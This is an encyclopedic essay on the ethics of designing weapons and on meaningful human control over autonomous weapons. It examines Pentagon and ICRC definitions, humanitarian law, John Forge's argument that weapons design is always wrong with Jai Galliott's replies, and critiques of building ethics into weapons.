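# Ethics in weapons design and meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

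## Autonomous weapons and the two questions about them

The ethics of weapons design concerns the people who specify, build and test weapons, rather than those who fire them. Much of the recent argument is about autonomous weapons. Once a person has switched them on, these machines find and attack targets without anyone choosing each one. The disagreement is over two questions. The first is whether weapons design can be compatible with ethical standards at all. The second is whether people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that picks its own targets, and what that control would have to consist of.

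### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it has spread well beyond the Pentagon. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once somebody has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it as the thing to attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

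Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what a person still has to do after switching it on, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how such weapons work. The weapon carries sensors and a "target profile", a generalised description of what it should attack, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It strikes when something in its surroundings matches the profile, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This does not require artificial intelligence. By the ICRC's definition a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

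The legal and moral debate concerns only two of a weapon's functions, selecting a target and attacking it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, calls these the "critical functions". A modern weapon may do many other things by itself, such as plot a route, keep its balance in wind, or follow a moving ship. A drone that flies itself to a position and waits for a pilot to choose a target is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, and neither is a missile that steers itself towards a ship that an officer has picked out. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, meaning that they attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

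A weapon that an officer sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific target group. One that an officer sends out to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific target group. This distinction is harder to apply in practice. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation which scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search the area for tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected.

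People also describe weapons by the human's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking targets. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself but a person can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these positions to the Pentagon's categories: in the loop is semi-autonomous, on the loop is "human-supervised", and out of the loop is fully autonomous. The match is slightly inexact. The directive's glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon, because it can select and attack targets without further input even though somebody could override it.

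To be on the loop, a person also needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a radio link or a physical switch (ICRC, 2019). A supervisor who sits in front of a screen but lacks any of these is not really on the loop.

The hardware does not always determine the operator's position. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under supervision, with an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator has to make the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The same drone could fall into either category, depending on how its users choose to run it. Some writers prefer finer scales of autonomy to these three positions.

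### Three machines

Three systems serve as standing examples, since an argument that looks convincing for one of them often looks odd for another.

A close-in defence gun is a warship's last protection against an incoming missile. On the Phalanx, the best-known gun of this type, a radar searches the air around the ship and a computer works out the speed and heading of whatever it detects. In automatic mode, if an object behaves like an attacking missile, the system tracks it, aims and fires without anyone pressing a trigger. The crew decide when to turn this mode on and can order the gun to cease fire, though they may have only seconds to do so. The ICRC counts such guns among the autonomous weapons already in service, and notes that militaries have run them under human supervision for years. The Phalanx in automatic mode is thus an autonomous weapon with people on the loop.

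The second machine is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area and destroys itself when it dives on a target. With many of these munitions, a person chooses the target; GIGA (2026), an overview from a research institute in Hamburg, puts the American Switchblade in that class. In the standing example, the user instead gives the munition an area to search, a time limit and a type of vehicle, such as one model of tank. The munition flies over the area, compares its sensor readings with a stored profile of that tank, and dives on a vehicle that matches. No one has seen the vehicle beforehand. Since a model of tank is not a specific target group, the munition is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. If it has no radio link to its user, the human is out of the loop.

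Israel's Harpy, a similar weapon, has been able to find and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. It is harder to establish how autonomous newer models are. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, an autonomous loitering munition. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

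The remaining machine is software that takes in sensor feeds and intelligence reports, picks out objects that may be worth attacking, and recommends them to a person. The person approves or rejects each recommendation, and a crew or another weapon carries out the strike only after an approval. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting, is one example. Directive 3000.09 treats "cuing" possible targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function as long as the operator keeps the decision to attack, and the ICRC excludes decision-support tools from its definition, so neither counts this software as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to also cover targeting software that can select and engage targets without an operator. The recommending system is a useful comparison because the software finds the targets while a person keeps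 the formal decision.

### What the law asks, and what ethics asks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds users of autonomous weapons as it binds users of any other weapon. Three of its principles matter most.

*Distinction* means that attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus can be a lawful target while it serves the army, but it is protected again once it goes back to carrying only civilians, even though it looks the same.

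*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an enemy supply truck, which is a lawful target, is parked beside a crowded market. A commander who expects a bomb to kill dozens of shoppers must not drop it to destroy that one truck. No formula fixes the point at which harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

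*Precautions in attack* are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is or choosing a different weapon or time. If an arms factory is empty at night and bombing it then would achieve just as much, the commander should not bomb it during the day shift.

With an ordinary weapon, a person can apply these rules to a particular target shortly before firing. The user of an autonomous weapon has to apply them earlier. In the ICRC's reading, a commander must judge at activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The commander has many more possible strikes to consider for a munition circling over a town than for a ship's gun on the open sea. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack"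 by such a weapon begins. It chooses activation because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment.

An act can be lawful without being right. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks is generally a lawful target, but the law leaves open whether it is right to kill him if he is a frightened conscript whose death will change nothing. Autonomous weapons raise the same question. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence wrote that an unmanned aircraft could fire based on its own sensors, with no human authorising the attack, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Someone who agrees can still think that something has gone wrong if no person decided that these particular people should die.

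L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarizes the ethical worries that humanitarian agencies raise as the loss of human agency, the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. A lawful attack could in principle raise all three. There are also ethical arguments for using autonomous weapons. The US government maintained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and put civilians at less risk. If that is true of some weapon, there is a moral reason to use it, even where the law would permit a cruder one.

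Law and ethics overlap in the Martens Clause, a provision that the Geneva Conventions repeat. It confirms that people remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", so lawyers cannot dismiss ethics entirely. But the two are still worth distinguishing. The ICRC treats the ethical concerns as something that states must address in addition to meeting their legal duties.

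### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons policy. In the spring of 2013, a government minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that this promise might exclude very little, since nobody imagines an autonomous weapon without at least some parameters set by a human. The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Two years later, it explained that "meaningful" meant more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observes that people soon dropped "over individual attacks", which left open whether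 the control was to be over attacks, weapons or the weapons' critical functions. People have disputed what "meaningful" requires ever since.

### The two questions

Someone who calls ethics and weapons design "mutually exclusive" could mean any of three different things. Suppose an engineer working on the loitering munition adds a time limit, so that it drops harmlessly into an empty field if it has found no tank after twenty minutes.

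The claim may be that ethics condemns all weapons design. On this view, the engineer should not be building the munition at all, and giving it a time limit does not change that. Whether or not this is right, it is a moral judgement about designing weapons. The view rules out any morally acceptable weapons design, and that conclusion depends on applying ethical standards to weapons design.

The claim may instead be that ethical terms make no sense when applied to weapons. On this view, the time limit might make the munition safer or more predictable, but calling it "more ethical" would be meaningless. If the claim also covers the design of weapons, then calling weapons design wrong would be meaningless too, so the claim is inconsistent with the view that all weapons design is wrong.

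The claim may also be a prediction about institutions. On this reading, ethical weapons design is possible in principle and the engineer's limit is a real improvement, but the ministry or the manufacturer will remove the limit once it reduces the weapon's range or loses them a contract. The evidence for or against this prediction is how such organisations have acted under pressure, and the other two claims do not depend on it.

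The question about control has two parts, which people often treat as one. The first is whether an autonomous weapon can be under human control at all. This can seem impossible because the definition of an autonomous weapon contains the words "without further intervention". Someone who thinks it is possible might point to the people around the machine, such as the crew who can stop the ship's gun from firing, or the officer who chose where the munition would search and for how long.

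The other part is whether people exercise control through the program itself. The munition dives on one vehicle and passes over another because people wrote a target profile, perhaps years earlier and in another country. Its behaviour could be a delayed and distant exercise of their control, or only an effect of something they once did. A person could hold that the ship's gun is under control because of the crew at the switch, and deny that the gun's program contributes anything to that control. But anyone who holds that people exercise control through a weapon that runs as its designers intended must accept that the weapon is, to that extent, already under human control.

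## The argument that designing weapons is always wrong

John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, has argued for about twenty years that designing weapons is always wrong. His argument does not rest on pacifism. In *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019), he accepts that individuals and states may defend themselves, and elsewhere he says that the Soviet Union was right to build tanks to fight the German invasion, though he objects to designing them.

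Forge uses "weapons research" to mean work that produces the plans, blueprints and know-how from which other people can make weapons. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge also includes work on the "command, control and communications hardware and software" that armies need to use those weapons. By that definition, someone who writes software that only recommends targets is also doing weapons research.

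### The premises

Forge, in *Designed to Kill* (2013), makes the case at book length. He gave a compressed version in a published exchange with the military ethicist Jai Galliott, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people without justification.
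3. The only justification, in either case, is good reason to believe that the act will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
4. Anyone with the skills and materials can make a weapon from its design, at any later time and in any place. A single weapon wears out.
5. A weapons designer therefore never has good reason to believe that her design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.

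It follows that designing weapons is always wrong.

A designer might object that she has never harmed anyone. Forge imagines a researcher who spends her days doing experiments and calculations and does not hurt even a laboratory animal. He answers the objection with the premise about providing the means to harm, which he calls the "means principle". The researcher knows that her laboratory exists to produce weapons and that weapons are for killing people and destroying things, so she has to justify supplying them, much as a soldier has to justify firing them.

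### What a weapon is for

She might also object to the description. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 assault rifle, preferred to say that he had been protecting his country. Forge replies by sorting the purposes of any artefact into three kinds.

The *primary* purpose is what the designer designs the thing to do. For an assault rifle, that is to kill or injure people by shooting them. A *derivative* purpose depends on the primary one. A guard may stop a fight by pointing the rifle without firing, but this works only because the rifle can kill. A *secondary* purpose is accidental and does not depend on the primary one. Forge's example is a soldier who cheers up a barrack room by sticking a long-stemmed flower in the barrel.

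Deterrence is a derivative purpose, because designing something that deters by threat of force requires designing something that harms. In *The Morality of Weapons Design and Development* (2018), Forge uses this reasoning to argue that "the means to harm" is the basic description of any weapon. The weapon can achieve the designer's other aims only by being a means to harm.

Forge also denies that any weapon is defensive by nature. A warship's close-in gun shoots at missiles rather than people, but it can protect a fleet on its way to invade another country. Forge makes the same point about missile defence. When Ronald Reagan announced his "Star Wars" programme in 1983, he seemed to want a shield against a Soviet first strike. The Soviets thought that the United States might strike first and then use the shield to stop any surviving Soviet missiles fired in retaliation.

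People can use a defensive system in a bad war, but that does not make harming people the system's primary purpose. The designers of the ship's gun built it to hit missiles. If "means to harm" covers everything that helps an army fight, it also covers things such as field kitchens. The premise about providing the means to harm fits a rifle or a loitering munition much better than it fits the ship's gun.

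The argument also applies to more accurate weapons. Suppose there is a hospital near a strategic bridge. A guided bomb would work better than an unguided one for an attacker who wants to destroy the bridge and spare the hospital, but also for an attacker who wants to hit the hospital. Forge concludes that guidance lets people hit their chosen target but does not influence their choice.

### Designs that outlast their wars

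Forge's distinction between making weapons and designing them is clearest in the case of the T-34, a Soviet tank of the Second World War. In the exchange with Galliott, he says that the Soviet factories were "altogether justified" in making T-34s to fight the Germans. The factory workers knew which war their tanks were for. But the design outlasted that war, and Soviet forces used tanks of the same type against the East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. A designer therefore has to answer for a much longer and less predictable future than a factory worker does.

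Kalashnikov's rifle had a similar history on a larger scale. He invented it in 1946, and factories in at least ten countries have since produced tens of millions. Forge accepts, for the sake of argument, that the North Vietnamese were right to defend their homeland with it. He finds it much harder to defend the Soviet soldiers who carried it into Afghanistan, and almost nobody would defend those who later used it to murder civilians in Iraq. These were physically different rifles, and the Vietnamese ones had probably rusted away by then. In 2006 Kalashnikov told *The Times* that he was distressed to see his guns used on peaceful people, but calmed himself by remembering why he had invented them.

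The German army's Mauser carbine dates from 1898. Between 1941 and 1945, German killing squads used it to murder at least a million people in the Soviet Union. The longest-lived design Forge knows of is the onager, a one-armed catapult that the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BCE and that enthusiasts still build.

The inventors of the atomic bomb lost control of it much faster. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on a bomb from 1935 because he feared that the Nazis would get one first. According to Forge, by the time the Manhattan Project had worked out the implosion design, it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. In June 1945, Szilard and other scientists signed a report proposing a demonstration of the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored the proposal and bombed two Japanese cities. The implosion design has since become part of the world's thermonuclear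 weapons.

But the line between making and designing weapons is less sharp than the tank example suggests. Forge himself mentions that the United States rearmed cruise missiles from its Cold War stockpile and fired them in the Gulf Wars. So manufacturers, like designers, can be wrong about which war a weapon will be used in, although the problem is more extreme for designers.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because they are all famous weapons, and weapons mostly become famous by spreading. Many designs presumably are never built, or go out of service without anyone copying them. Forge's history shows that a design can be used in ways its designer did not intend, with terrible results, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

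### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what a designer would have to do to follow the argument. Suppose an engineer in an invaded country designs a rifle. Soldiers armed with it kill 20,000 invaders and, by ending the invasion, prevent 50,000 deaths. Over the next sixty years, other armies and militias copy the rifle and kill 45,000 people with it in wars of conquest and massacres. Some countries also use copies to defend themselves, which prevents 25,000 deaths after subtracting the attackers they kill.

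Suppose also that without her design the later users would have carried other rifles and killed 40,000 of the 45,000 anyway, and that the defenders would have prevented the same 25,000 deaths.

| What the engineer counts (invented figures) | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | At least as many prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the war she designed it for | 50,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| That war and the later wrongful uses | 50,000 | 65,000 | No |
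| That war and all later uses | 75,000 | 65,000 | Yes |
| That war, and only those later deaths that would not have happened without her design | 50,000 | 25,000 | Yes |

Kalashnikov took comfort in the top row. Forge would reject that, because his test sets no time limit on the harm that counts. But if later harm counts, later benefits presumably should too, and in this case they reverse the verdict again. The bottom row is more favorable to the engineer, but it can also count against her, because if a colleague would have designed an equally good rifle in time for the invasion, her work did not prevent the 50,000 deaths either.

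The engineer has to decide without this table. Suppose she is confident that the rifle will prevent 50,000 deaths and cause 20,000 in the current war, but thinks that later uses will cause a net 5,000 deaths or, if the rifle spreads around the world, 200,000. If she gives the worse outcome a 10 per cent chance, the expected later toll is 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = 24,500. The total is then 44,500 deaths, fewer than the 50,000 prevented, so the rifle passes. At 20 per cent, the later toll is 44,000 and the total is 64,000, so it fails. The result changes at about 13 per cent.

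The best version of Forge's point seems to be that nobody designing a rifle in 1946 could have distinguished a 10 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance. The designer may have a hopeful guess about the next sixty years, but she has no good reason to trust it.

Forge words the last premise more strongly, writing that a designer cannot have good reason to believe that her creation "will only have justified uses". That is surely true, but his test does not require every use to be justified. In the third row of the table, people use the rifle in massacres, yet it still prevents more deaths than it causes. Since some bad uses are not enough to fail the test, the argument has to be that the balance is unknowable.

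### How well the premises hold up

Almost nobody disputes that harming people needs a justification. The means principle is also plausible, but it may not be as strict as the rule against harming. Someone selling a gun to a stranger has a duty to find out something about the buyer. We do not usually demand that the seller foresee every use of the gun, and we blame the shooter more than the seller. If designers are like sellers, they must take serious care over who gets their work, which is a weaker requirement than Forge's.

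The rule about what counts as a justification conflicts with common views about self-defence. If two men try to murder a third, most people think that he may kill both of them if he has to. He would then cause more harm than he prevented, because two people would die so that one could live. One could reply that attackers lose some of their protection against harm. But then the harms do not all count equally, and the engineer could argue that the 20,000 invaders have also lost some of their protection.

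The premise about copying is truer of some weapons than others. A rifle is simple enough for factories almost anywhere to make. A ship's gun with a search radar requires a warship to carry it and substantial industry to build it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a targeting program is of little use without the sensor feeds and intelligence reports it relies on.

Later uses can also be good. Forge lists Robert Watson-Watt, whom he calls the inventor of radar, among the people who did weapons research because their country was in danger, and radar now helps keep airliners from colliding. Watson-Watt could not have calculated those benefits in advance any more than Kalashnikov could have calculated the deaths, so ignorance of the future does not by itself count against designing weapons. Forge counts it against the designer because he thinks she must show that her work is justified,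 which she cannot do if she is unable to tell whether it will do more good or harm.

### A just war as the justification

A designer might seem justified if she is helping her country fight a just war. Under just war theory, the main tradition of moral thinking about when and how to fight, a state may resist aggression as long as the war is proportionate. This condition applies to the whole war rather than a single attack, and it requires that the war's harms not greatly exceed its benefits.

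Forge (2009), in *Proportionality, just war theory and weapons innovation*, argues that nobody can apply the proportionality condition to a war that introduces new weapons before the fighting starts, because new designs always add harms that lie too far in the future to estimate by then. In his 2018 book, he concludes that weapons design is incompatible with just war theory, even though many people would use that theory to justify it.

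*The Real Costs of War*, a chapter of that book, adds what Forge calls the "practical argument". A designer needs her justification when she decides whether to join a project. Even if the war later turns out to have been worth its costs, she could not have verified that at the time. Forge admits that people can sometimes estimate a war's costs, which might seem to allow an exception. He thinks such wars are short and the winning coalition has overwhelming force, so there is neither the need nor the time to design new weapons.

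The same chapter has a more pessimistic argument for readers who do not accept this one. Forge doubts that states consult just war theory at all when they go to war. He thinks they follow their own interests, so a designer cannot be sure that her government will never use her work for aggression.

The just war argument may rule out too much. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees that judgements of proportionality rest on complex and controversial estimates, but he still makes them. He recalls in *Proportionality and Necessity* that before the 1991 Gulf War, some critics called it disproportionate because they expected it to set off a wider war in the Middle East. Both they and those who disagreed with them were making forecasts. If uncertainty about long-term harms made such forecasts worthless, no state could justify a long defensive war, with or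 without new weapons. Forge could accept this, but it would bring him close to the pacifism that he says his argument does not need.

### The exchange with Galliott

Jai Galliott, who worked on military ethics at the University of New South Wales, agrees with Forge that designers are responsible for uses they intended or could reasonably have foreseen. He also thinks that the designer of an autonomous weapon shares responsibility if it malfunctions and kills civilians, since she knew that the programming might be imperfect, but he denies that she should therefore avoid such work.

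Galliott complains that Forge's position "admits no shades of grey". Large teams design modern weapons, and it seems natural to hold some members more responsible than others. Forge answers that responsibility does not come in degrees but blame does. In his view, an engineer who helped design a weapon later used to kill is responsible for the harm, along with others, and how much she is to blame depends on the circumstances.

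Forge's remarks about responsibility are hard to reconcile. He says one surely cannot hold Paul Mauser responsible for massacres in the 1940s, and that designers are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to expect the conflict in which those killings happened. Later in the exchange, he says Kalashnikov could not have foreseen the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953 but is responsible, "among others". Perhaps he thinks Kalashnikov is responsible for supplying the means but not for the individual deaths.

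Galliott's complaint weakens the argument less than it seems to. Degrees of responsibility affect how harshly we should judge an engineer afterwards, but if the project is wrong, an engineer who writes one per cent of its code is still taking part in something wrong.

#### "Someone worse will build it"

Galliott offers a stronger reply, arguing that the more power and resources people have, the more they ought to act when a problem arises. Defence companies are well placed to anticipate the risks of a weapon that learns. If conscientious ones refuse the work, "a less reputable manufacturer" may take it up, and fixing the results afterwards will be costly. A responsible team could design a weapon that recognises the Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike, or program it with the locations of schools and hospitals.

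The chance to add safeguards justifies an engineer in joining a weapons project only if someone else really would build the weapon without her and their version would be worse. She must also have enough influence to keep her safeguards in the finished product, and her work must not make the worse version easier to build.

Szilard reasoned this way about the atomic bomb, and by Forge's account he was wrong about what the other side was doing. The research went ahead anyway, and he could not control what the government did with it. This is only one case, but the fear that someone worse will build the weapon is strongest in wartime, when it is hardest to check whether that fear is justified.

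Forge's premise about copying also applies to the safeguards. Someone who copies the weapon can delete the code that aborts a strike on a Red Cross vehicle, or change it so that the weapon uses the symbol to target ambulances. The earlier example of the guided bomb beside the hospital raises the same problem. Galliott's safeguards could still save lives when an army wants to use them, and if that army is going to buy the weapon from somebody anyway, this may be enough.

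Forge does not go through these conditions in the exchange. He answers that a designer is not accountable for the consequences of declining to do weapons research. "Failure to prevent harm", he writes, is not morally blameworthy in his system. If that is right, it does not matter how likely a worse builder is to take her place, or how bad that builder would be.

#### What states need

Galliott also argues that states settle the hardest international problems by force and need people to do the work. He even suggests that it can be morally wrong for a designer to refuse a task that requires her and that everyone else has approved. He adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would prevent states from using them against an enemy's, and that states might intervene more often to stop atrocities if they could send machines instead of soldiers.

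Forge responds that if everyone agreed to a ban, there would be no such weapons, and that this would be good. In *Science and the Morality of Weapons Research* (2021), he says that without weapons research there would be no wars and no thermonuclear arsenals. Galliott thinks people would find other ways to fight. More importantly, Forge is describing a world in which everyone stops designing weapons, but an engineer has to decide what to do while others continue. A country that stopped alone could go on making its old weapons while its neighbours designed new ones.

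But public approval is weak support for Galliott's side. A public can approve of a war of conquest, and he does not explain why its approval should settle the matter for an engineer who can see what the weapon is for. His point about intervention can also be used against him. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) observes that technologies which reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians can make the use of force more likely. States that are more willing to use force may be more willing to start bad wars as well as to stop massacres.

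#### Cars and trucks

Finally, Galliott argues that Forge's reasoning would condemn most technology. Cars kill people, and their designers cannot foresee every use either, but we regulate cars instead of banning their design. According to Forge, the ethicist David Resnik made the same criticism in a 2014 review of *Designed to Kill*.

Forge answers by appealing to the three kinds of purpose. If a terrorist drives a Mack truck into a crowd, the truck's designer is not responsible, because trucks are for hauling goods and killing with one is a secondary use. He says weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

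This answer works well for trucks. The premise about providing the means to harm applies only to things whose purpose is to harm, so the unpredictable uses of trucks don't make designing them wrong. The answer works less well for technology that has both civilian and military uses. An engineer might train an image-recognition program to find vehicles in satellite pictures for traffic planners, and an army might later use it to find tanks. On Forge's account, she has done nothing wrong, but a colleague who wrote nearly the same program for the army has. Forge can accept this because he cares what the designer intends the program to do. But the two programs could have identical effects, and unpredictable effects were supposed to make weapons design unjustifiable.

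### The premises that carry the conclusion

Alex Leveringhaus, a philosopher who has reviewed two of Forge's books, sums up Forge's thesis as saying that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable. In his 2021 review of *The Morality of Weapons Research*, he calls this a "formidable challenge" for practical ethics and says that how to deal with it "remains to be seen".

One can accept much of what Forge says without concluding that all weapons design is wrong. Harming needs justification, designers supply the means to harm, and designs outlast the wars they were made for. To conclude from these claims that weapons design is always wrong, Forge also needs to demand near certainty about future uses and deny that people have a duty to prevent harm.

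If a designer needs only a reasonable estimate, she could go ahead in the worked example as long as she had grounds for putting the chance of the worst outcome well below 13 per cent. She would sometimes be permitted to design weapons, though never obliged to.

Forge used to hold a similar view. *The Morality of weapons research* (Forge, 2004) allowed exceptions given "a strong assurance" that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he advised scientists to do weapons research only when their country faced an immediate threat. He said they should keep the patents, license the designs to the state until the threat had passed, and then see that the remaining weapons were destroyed. He conceded that this might be utopian, and the Manhattan Project's scientists probably could not have enforced a patent against the United States Army. But the proposal does treat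 control over a design as a matter of degree.

Other writers assign control to institutions. Seumas Miller, a philosopher who works on dangerous research, argues in *Chemical industry*, a chapter of a 2018 book, that some weapons research may be "dual use", meaning roughly that people can use it for good or for serious harm. He holds many people and organisations jointly responsible for managing that risk through a "web of prevention", a set of connected regulations. Forge called Miller's book the best work on dual use that he had read. In a later article, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), Miller would prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop but accept some with a human on the loop, under restrictive conditions.

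On Miller's approach, a designer does not have to foresee every use of her work, provided that other people will be able to restrict it later. This is reassuring only to the extent that the institutions responsible for those restrictions last. The Soviet state was right to build T-34s in 1943, but the same state sent them into Budapest in 1956.

*Jus Ante Bellum and AI-enabled Weapons* (2025) is about how states can prepare for war ethically, and includes a requirement that they put AI-enabled weapons through rigorous testing and legal review. This is sensible, but it does not answer Forge's argument, because even tests that show a munition can tell a tank from a tractor cannot show who will own the design in thirty years.

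Suppose instead that people have some duty to prevent harm. Most of us think that a passer-by who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep his shoes dry has done something wrong. If so, an engineer who declines to design an air defence that would save a city needs a justification. She cannot be certain about that choice either. If Forge's demand for assurance still stands, she does wrong whatever she does, and she can only work out which wrong is worse by estimating the likely harms on each side. The demand for assurance was supposed to rule out such estimates.

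Galliott rejects both the demand and the denial, so he thinks designing a weapon can be a duty. One could take a position between his and the view that designing weapons is always wrong, holding that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm. A designer might then have to expect a weapon to prevent, say, twice as many deaths as it causes. The hypothetical rifle would meet that standard in the first war, where it prevents 50,000 deaths and causes 20,000, but not when all its later uses are included, since the totals are then 75,000 prevented and 65,000 caused.

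This seems more believable than denying that failing to prevent harm is ever blameworthy. It would still rule out a lot of weapons work, especially in peacetime, when the harm a new design might prevent is as speculative as the harm it might cause. It would also count more heavily against a cheap munition that many countries could copy than against a gun useful only to someone with a warship.

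## The argument that "ethical weapons" is a contradiction

The other two arguments that ethics and weapons design are incompatible do not depend on Forge's. Some critics hold that whatever an engineer can build into a weapon is no longer ethics. Others think that armies and manufacturers talk about ethics mainly to make their weapons acceptable, and abandon ethical limits once those limits put them at a disadvantage.

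### What a specification leaves out

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, comes close to the view that nobody can build ethics into a weapon in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025). Schwarz sees ethics as something open-ended that people do in relation to one another. Someone who decides whether to kill has to consider the particular people involved, take responsibility for the choice, and sometimes conclude that the rules are wrong. Engineers, however, have to settle in advance what a machine will measure and what it will do with each result, which produces a rule that the machine either follows or breaks. On this view, it makes no sense to call a weapon ethical, even if it complies with a rule.

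With a loitering munition that searches for one model of tank, an officer who looked at the tank before firing might see the crew climbing out with their hands up, or a farmer towing a wreck to a scrapyard. The engineers could write both cases into the program if they thought of them, but the officer can also notice something that nobody anticipated.

Schwarz has two further objections to AI. The first is that moral deliberation takes time, while militaries want AI because it is fast. The second is that software that marks a person as a target treats that person as an object, which makes it easier for people to abandon moral restraint. The second hardly applies to the warship's gun, which shoots at missiles. In *Engineering Moral Failure?*, her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Schwarz says she is concerned with weapons that use AI to work out what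 or who is a target, not with older systems like the gun.

Much of Schwarz's chapter is about philosophers who defend such weapons. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, for example, argue that armies should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons because only beings with a conscience can suffer trauma from an order to kill, and it is ethically imperative to minimise trauma in war. Schwarz objects that this argument ignores the people whom the weapons would target, and she is right that neither premise counts their deaths. But a philosopher could easily add a premise about those deaths, so this kind of argument doesn't have to leave them out.

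*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler's chapter from a Pentagon teaching and research centre in Hawaii, draws a similar line between ethics and compliance. A record of how a system reached its output does not provide accountability, because that requires a person who has to answer for what happened. Reliability is also different from moral judgement. For example, engineers might train a system in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, and an army might then use it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary. The system would work as its makers certified but pick out the wrong people. Filler blames whoever relied on the certificate without looking at the context.

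Filler does not conclude that armies should do without such systems. On this account, a commander who wants to keep clean hands and so refuses a more discriminating tool accepts avoidable civilian deaths.

Complying with a rule is different from judging a case, and the phrase "ethical weapon" is misleading if it suggests that the weapon judges. But the rule itself can still reflect an ethical judgment. Building codes, for example, often require a second staircase in tall buildings. The staircase itself is not ethical, and a landlord may install it only to pass inspection, but people wrote the requirement because they thought tenants should not die in a fire.

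Schwarz herself wants ethical thought to inform laws and rules, but she fears that people will follow the rules and stop thinking. That is a good reason to keep questioning rules, though it does not make all of them equally empty. She also asks militaries to consider "maximally restrictive ideas about the use of violence", which would themselves have to be written down.

### Moral limits in the form of design rules

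Governments have been turning moral judgements into design rules since at least 1868. The Russian army had developed a bullet that exploded on contact with something as soft as a human body, and Russia invited other governments to St Petersburg to renounce it. Their declaration said that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so one that explodes inside him adds suffering for no military gain. The governments therefore gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that engineers can apply without any moral theory.

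The 400-gram limit was outdated by the Second World War, when fighter aircraft fired much lighter explosive shells at each other. Lawyers came to read the declaration as a rule against exploding bullets meant for people. This fits Schwarz's view that morality goes stale when it is fixed in a rule. But the declaration also left room for updates. In a clause quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018), the governments reserved the right to reach further agreements as science improved their armaments.

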